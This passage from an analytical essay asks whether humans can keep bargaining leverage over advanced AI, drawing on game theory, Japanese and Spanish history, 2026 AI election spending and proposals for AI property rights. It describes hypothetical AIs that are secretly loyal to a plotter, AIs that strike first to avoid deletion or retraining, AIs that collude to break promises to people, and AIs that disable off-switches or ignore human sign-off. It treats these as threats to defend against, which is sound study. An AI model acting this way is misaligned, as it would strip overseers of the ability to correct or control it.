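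Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none does is about 0.6%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. Real officers influence each other, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

Having many robots wouldn't by itself provide the same protection. If 10,000 military robots run on copies of one model, they may all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. Their response therefore depends heavily on how their developers train them. Forethought expects pressure to make them follow the law and ethical rules, and doesn't assume that they would obey their leader blindly. In one of its scenarios, the military rushes to buy robots during a crisis, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the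 head of state, but nobody says clearly which comes first when the two conflict.

A developer could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to someone. If a chief executive used such a system to build the next one, the loyalty could pass from model to model and eventually into the army's systems. Forethought notes that researchers have already built small demonstrations of models with hidden goals. A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

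After a coup, the new ruler could use AI workers to keep the economy running through a general strike. She could also use them to replace the people who had helped her. In selectorate theory, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power are called the winning coalition, and hers could shrink to almost nobody.

All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, and much of it requires armies and governments to have handed it important jobs. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly greater if one AI project is well ahead of the rest. Rivalry would help, because if A ran the drones and B ran the communications, a plotter would need both. The same would be true if the army bought its systems from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends. But if A and B could reach a deal, the plotter might need no human help.

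### Why the powerful might want a human mandate

Human influence could last even without force or money behind it, because law and legitimacy can settle who gives way even among parties able to fight. People follow a judge's ruling partly because they expect everyone else to follow it, though the judge commands no army. Rival AIs might similarly seek the approval of a human parliament or electorate, because each could use it to predict what the others would do.

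Suppose ten groups of AI systems control the factories and power stations, and must decide whether A or B should run a disputed region. Each group gains 10 if it supports the side that most of the others support, and 1 if it supports the side it prefers. If each group expects the others to follow a human vote, a group that prefers the loser gets 10 by supporting the winner and only 1 by supporting the loser. The vote therefore decides who runs the region, even though the voters couldn't force any group to follow it.

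People could demand something in return for this service. If the AIs could replace the human vote only by risking a conflict that would leave each group worse off by 3 on average, they would accept human demands that left each group worse off by anything less than 3. But in this example, a tribunal of other AIs could replace the human voters and work just as well, if each AI expected the rest to follow it. The human voters' advantage would be that they were already in place, and it would last only while replacing them looked risky.

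Japan's emperors show how much a mandate can matter to people with armies. Military rulers called shoguns governed Japan for most of the period from the late twelfth century to 1868. The emperors had few soldiers and often little money, but the shoguns still took their title from them. When several domains rebelled against the last shogun in 1868, they won the court's backing and carried an imperial banner into battle, and some of the shogun's allies changed sides or stayed out of the fighting.

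The emperor had little freedom to choose, though. He was 15, and the rebels already controlled the palace. In 1336 another warlord, Ashikaga Takauji, had dealt with a hostile emperor by installing a different one, and Japan then had two rival courts for more than fifty years. Competing armies wanted the emperor's approval, but they could get it by capturing him or finding a substitute. AIs might similarly capture a human mandate by persuading voters or choosing which officials to recognise.

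After 1868 the imperial family kept its position while the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, lost theirs. Carvalho points out that peasant conscripts with modern rifles could beat the most skilled swordsmen. The samurai had been valuable mainly for fighting, which others could now do better, whereas the emperor's value had never depended on his strength.

In 1981, armed police officers stormed Spain's parliament as part of an attempted military coup. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution, and the coup collapsed by the next day. He had hardly any force of his own, but he was formally the commander-in-chief, and the generals he had to win over had been trained to obey him. AIs would respect a human parliament in the same way only if somebody had trained them to, or if they had reasons of their own.

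Skeptics of Patel's idea that AIs would accept human law argue that groups rarely seem to keep their political power after losing all their economic power. The history of Britain's aristocracy mostly supports this objection, since the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, after industry had overtaken land as a source of wealth. The British monarchy kept its office by giving up nearly all its power to govern.

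Pensioners are a partial exception, since politicians in rich democracies are very careful not to annoy them even though they no longer work. But pensioners often own homes and savings, and younger voters expect to be old themselves one day, whereas AIs will never become human. The historical cases suggest that a powerless group can keep a title, an income or an occasional decisive say for a very long time, but give much less reason to expect that it will keep governing.

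### How AI companies courted voters and governments in 2026

In 2026, rival AI companies and their investors courted voters. People made the decisions and paid for the advertisements, and no AI system was seeking votes for itself.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman was another major donor (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A competing network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53, a California bill, now law, on the safety of the most powerful models, in September 2025.

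NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Stan cites a tracker that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money went on advertising, which gave voters nothing they could keep, so this was not vote buying of the kind Dal Bó describes.

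The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry removed one opponent without gaining a supporter of light regulation.

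Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the fight. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The employees could influence him because OpenAI still needed them.

In the general election on 3 November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. Ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it put much of its money into safe seats. In the competitive Senate race in South Carolina, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

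Voters had grown more suspicious of the AI industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape important races as the Democrats won control of Congress. But the Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses these elections, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

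Candidates who accepted help didn't always do much for their backers in return. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. This is a commitment problem with the roles reversed, since the company pays first and the human may not deliver. Even so, access to politicians can be useful to a company that only wants to stop a law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so a company may need to win over only a few senators to block it.

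The companies had also been courting the White House. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

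Six companies accepted the same voluntary terms and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That isn't necessarily collusion, since common safety standards can be good for the public. But the government could have made the companies compete, for example by offering contracts or permits to whichever accepted the strictest inspection. Trump had the most power to demand more, but he has argued for light regulation and had little wish to. The public benefits little from leverage over rival companies if its representatives don't want to use it.

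Local voters were more willing to refuse. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and the side favouring limits won 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures, with some towns banning all data centres and others banning those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). This is close to the leverage in the original kingmaker argument, because AI companies need land and electricity and these voters withheld permission to use them.

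A company that one town turns away can try another, so refusal affects the AI industry as a whole only if many places refuse at once. State law also protects many projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that new limits may make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners will face less competition and can charge higher rents. Votes meant to restrain the AI industry may therefore have helped the companies that had already built.

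## Can humans turn temporary leverage into lasting protection?

People who get a good deal while AI systems need them still have to hold on to it afterwards. Suppose people can claim 30% of the gains from AI system A's work while A needs their help against its rival B. Once A no longer needs them, they could force it to give them only 2%, but A promises to keep giving them 30%. (The figures for A and B in this section are again made up.) Breaking that promise would let A keep another 28% of the gains, so a purely self-interested A will keep the promise only if breaking it would lose A more than that.

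The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A declining state can't rely on a rising state to keep its promises, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains why states strike first and why they fight over things that would make whoever holds them stronger.

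Goldstein applies this to people and AI. In a simple version of his model, people and an AI, A, divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war now would destroy 20 of each, and the winner would take the rest. People have a 70% chance of winning now but only a 5% chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 70% of 160, or 112, to people. If they keep the peace, A can give them at most 100 this year, and next year they can expect only 4, which is 5% of the 80 a war would leave. That totals 104, so people would fight even if A offered them everything it had this year. Both sides would do better if A could reliably promise people 113 over the two years, since A would keep 87 instead of the 48 it expects from war.

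The size of the shift matters. If people still had a 20% chance next year, they could expect 16 then, and A could keep the peace by being generous now.

### Who would make A pay?

People can't punish a broken promise themselves, since 2% is already the most they could enforce, but rival AIs might. Suppose four equally strong AIs have each promised people 30%, and each would lose 12 points for every other AI that stopped trading with it. If one AI broke its promise and the other three cut it off, it would save 28 points but lose 36. If two broke their promises together and kept trading with each other, each would lose only 24 and come out ahead. If all four did it, none would lose anything. People would therefore be in danger even if only two of the four AIs colluded.

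The other AIs also need a reason to punish A. They would lose business by cutting A off, and A made its promise to people rather than to them. B might still punish A if it expected A to cheat B next, or if people could reward B for doing so, though by then people may have little to offer. Any proposal for lasting protection has to give the other AIs such a reason, or ensure that A loses by breaking its promise even if nobody punishes it.

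### One law for people and robots

In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry more about whether they will share a law with future robots than about whether they will share values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree would look for friends, low prices and protection from theft, rather than seek out a place where everyone was short, stupid and sickly or study surveys of the locals' beliefs. Hanson thinks people could live among vastly more capable robots on the same terms as that retiree, with enough income for "a comfortable if not central place".

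Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. If they do, a robot that ignores the robbery of a human pensioner weakens the law that protects its own savings. He also says people might worry that newcomers would vote to overturn the law or be unhappy enough to revolt.

One reader asked why developers who could make robots value obeying the law couldn't give them other good values too. The question suggests that Hanson's proposal needs either some success at alignment or a selfish reason for AIs to obey. Another reader objected that fair markets have existed only where people stopped elites from cheating, so the law would have to prevent any one power from taking over. Hanson describes a good arrangement but says less about why powerful AIs would keep to it.

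### Making peace more valuable than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer a selfish reason. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Their model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. It concerns AIs of roughly human ability, which might defeat people but would run a real risk of losing.

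Under current law, a developer owns its AI and can delete it. If an AI shares 40% of its developer's goals, Salib and Goldstein expect the developer to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first. The developer benefits from replacing the AI, but everyone else shares the risk that it will fight back.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
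|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People can attack the AIs by, for example, switching them off or retraining them. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

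Threatening the AIs with punishment won't help, because they already expect deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. An AI would do better by obeying than by attacking only if people left it with more than 1,000. People could do that and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone if exploiting it earned 5,000, but not if it earned 3,999. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money.

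A contract in which both sides promise not to attack is no use either, because the victim of a successful attack would be unable to sue. Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order whichever side cheated to pay. In the model, each such deal earns each side 3. After 1,667 deals, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

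Peace is then the best outcome for both sides, but each still does better to attack if it expects the other to. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The more future trade is worth, the more likely an attack by the other side must be before attacking becomes the better choice. If the trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a 0.1% chance that the other will attack is enough. If it is worth 30,000, peace is still better until that chance reaches about 96%. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the AIs, because giving up that advantage would convincingly signal that people meant to cooperate.

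The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look safer than it is. In the model, an AI that attacks after a thousand deals ends up with a total of 5,000, as if it had lost its earlier gains. A real attacker would presumably keep those gains and compare the 5,000 with the value of the deals still to come, so peace would hold only while at least 1,667 deals remained.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That holds only if the discount is very small. If there were a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade would end for good, all future deals together would be worth only 3,000 on average, less than the 5,000 from an attack. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than the attack.

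Trade could end if AIs no longer needed anything from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage might keep human work worth buying for a long time, but they accept that their scheme fails if it doesn't. The scheme also fails if the AIs are short of something people need to live, such as energy. In the first example, A would keep paying 30% as long as peaceful trade with people was worth more than 28 to it. Contracts would help people get the full value of that trade, but they wouldn't stop the value from falling.

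Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were people with similar abilities, and neither could expect to replace the other with machines.

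### Would AIs fear being next?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to respect human property even if human labour became worthless. He supposes that people live entirely off what they own, and that many AIs own property under the same law. If the AIs took everything from people, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next. The same fear would stop others from working and investing, so even an AI that kept its property would have less to buy.

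Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. He says they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans but mostly because seizing everything would destroy trust in property rights. He also points to the economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921.

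Neither example closely matches the case of humans and AIs. The Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property, while AIs might threaten only human property. Alaska's wealth is less than 1% of the American total, so the other states would gain little by taking it. Humans would own nearly everything when the first very capable AIs arrived, so the temptation to take it would be far greater.

Suppose ten equal AIs together own 70% of everything, and people own the other 30%. Taking the human share would raise each AI's holding from 7% to 10%. A purely selfish AI would refuse only if it thought joining in created more than a 30% chance of losing everything later. If people owned just 2%, a chance of slightly over 2% would be enough to deter it. Fear of the precedent may therefore protect a small human share much better than a large one, which fits Hanson's picture of a comfortable retirement.

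In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would see theft from people as a precedent for theft from AIs. A person who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Likewise, AIs could refuse to do business with anyone who stole from an AI, but not mind theft from people.

They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people will end up with nearly all the power. They don't claim to know when or how this will happen, only that the arrangement won't last because it is so far out of line with what each group can do.

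Mice are a rather convenient comparison, because they can't meaningfully own anything, notice a theft or agree to a trade. Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't talk to each other, whereas people and AIs can. A three-year-old can't manage property either, but she can inherit a house and keep it because adults look after it for her, under laws written by people who were once children themselves. People would need AIs that were willing to look after their property in the same way.

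American history gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. The United States took land from the Cherokee and other Native nations in the 1830s, and its white citizens went on buying, selling and inheriting land. Assadi replies that removal hurt the United States, because other Native nations then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars got worse. That may be true, but removal didn't make settlers fear losing their own farms.

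Assadi has to assume that AIs can't reliably distinguish between taking from people and taking from each other. He thinks this is most likely if AI develops slowly and many kinds of AI work alongside people in companies, so that AIs and humans don't obviously form opposing sides. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI ability from software improvements alone at only 5–10%. He also expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but not perfectly, since neural networks are hard to interpret and one party could hide a flaw in an enforcer they build together.

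Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that AIs can recognise a rule that protects only AIs and trust each other not to exclude anyone else. Inspecting each other's minds would help with the trust. But a weak AI might ask why the rule should protect it, if people were excluded because they couldn't fight back. A rule that covers "everyone who can defend themselves" is less comforting to the weakest AIs than one that covers everyone, so they might want the law to keep protecting people. It is as uncertain whether their wishes would count as it is for people.

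### Asking for power instead of payments

If A can't bind itself to pay later, people might do better to ask for things that leave them stronger later. Suppose they can take 30% this year and then enforce only 2% a year for the next nine years, for a total of 48 percentage points. If they instead accept 20% this year plus a safeguard that lets them enforce 15% a year afterwards, the total is 155. The vote worked roughly like this for poorer people, who could keep using it.

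Goldstein explains that A would resist because a bargain over whether people can switch an AI off, or whether it may improve itself, changes how strong each side will be the next time they bargain. Such bargains are unusually hard to make, and A would much rather pay cash. People have the best chance of getting a safeguard while A and B both need them so badly that whichever one refused would lose to the other.

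**Keeping several independent developers** would help keep the rivals comparably strong, as the argument assumes. Governments could do this by blocking mergers or by buying from more than one supplier. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI of broadly human ability might discourage investment in any others, so rivalry might not survive if governments did nothing. The drawback is that competitors duplicate each other's work and have less time for safety. Separate companies also give little protection if they train similar AIs on the same cloud provider's computers, since all the systems might then break their promises together. This measure works only if governments can overrule AI companies, but most of it would have to happen early, while governments still have that power.

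**Easy switching** supports the premise that people can choose between rivals and withdraw their support. If moving its records and software from A to B would cost a hospital 10, A can offer terms worth up to 10 less than B's without losing the hospital. Common file formats and a right to transfer data would lower that cost, but they would also make it harder for companies to offer features that work only with their own systems and create more opportunities to steal private data. Easy switching preserves customers' leverage only while their business matters to A, and it doesn't help if A and B offer equally bad terms.

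**Human ownership of computing and power supplies** would let people keep resources that could decide the contest. Leases could be more useful than legal title alone. If people rented chips to A for a year at a time, they would have to trust its promises for only a year before deciding whether to renew. But requiring human ownership would limit the property rights that Salib and Goldstein and Assadi want to give AIs, and it would slow growth if AIs could use the chips better as owners. It also depends heavily on the influence it is supposed to protect, because owners would have little control over the chips if the data centre's automated doors kept them out or no police force would help.

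Salib and Goldstein suggest defences that would work even without a loyal police force. One is an off-switch that could shut down all copies of a dangerous AI. A has 70 if it keeps its promise to people. If it breaks the promise, it has 98 if the switch fails and nothing if the switch works. A will therefore keep its promise as long as the switch has at least a 29% chance of working, so the switch needn't be reliable. Another defence is a system that would cripple advanced chip production after an AI takeover, which would hurt AIs more than people. Either could deter all the AIs at once, which punishment by rivals can't do. But people would have to be willing to use them, the AIs would have strong reason to disable them first, and an accident could do great damage.

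**Human sign-off** supports the premise that AIs can't get what they need more easily from a substitute. Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and possibly from getting better at tasks that people still do best. They point out that AIs with property would have something to lose by breaking such rules. The penalty would depend on how much a breach helped an AI escape control, since it might cause no immediate harm.

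If a careful check takes ten minutes, a thousand decisions a day need about 21 full-time reviewers, and a million need about 21,000. Human approval is therefore practical only for a limited number of important decisions, such as starting a large training run or connecting a new power station. The reviewers also have to understand what they are approving and be hard to bribe. Unless the machinery can't start without their approval, the requirement is only a legal one, and AIs could ignore it once the law no longer deterred them.

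**AI delegates**, which bargain on people's behalf, could help people judge the rivals' offers. They might also reduce the disadvantage that Ruthenis describes, since a delegate could read a thousand proposals as quickly as A and B could write them. A delegate could get people closer to the full value of what they have to offer, but it couldn't increase that value. It could also betray them. If it runs on A's model, people are asking A to negotiate with itself. They could use delegates from several developers and compare the advice, though any biases the delegates all share would remain. Compared with the other measures, this one depends less on people's existing influence and more on developers learning to build at least one AI that people can trust.

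**Slowing development** supports most of the premises for a while. It gives people more time to build safeguards and makes sudden changes in power less likely. Goldstein recommends limits on how fast AI abilities grow, because fast, uneven changes make bargaining hardest. When power shifts gradually, he notes, the two sides may be able to adjust the terms as they go. In the two-year example, a limit that left people with a 20% chance next year instead of 5% would make peace possible.

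Slowing AI development would delay medical and economic benefits, and any company or country that refused to slow down could gain on the rest. Rivals would also have to coordinate their pace, which could make it easier for them to collude against the public on other matters. Governments could reduce that risk by limiting the pace themselves. For now, AI developers depend on human staff, chip factories and building permits, so people have several ways to enforce a limit. They would have fewer if they waited until AIs could do that work.
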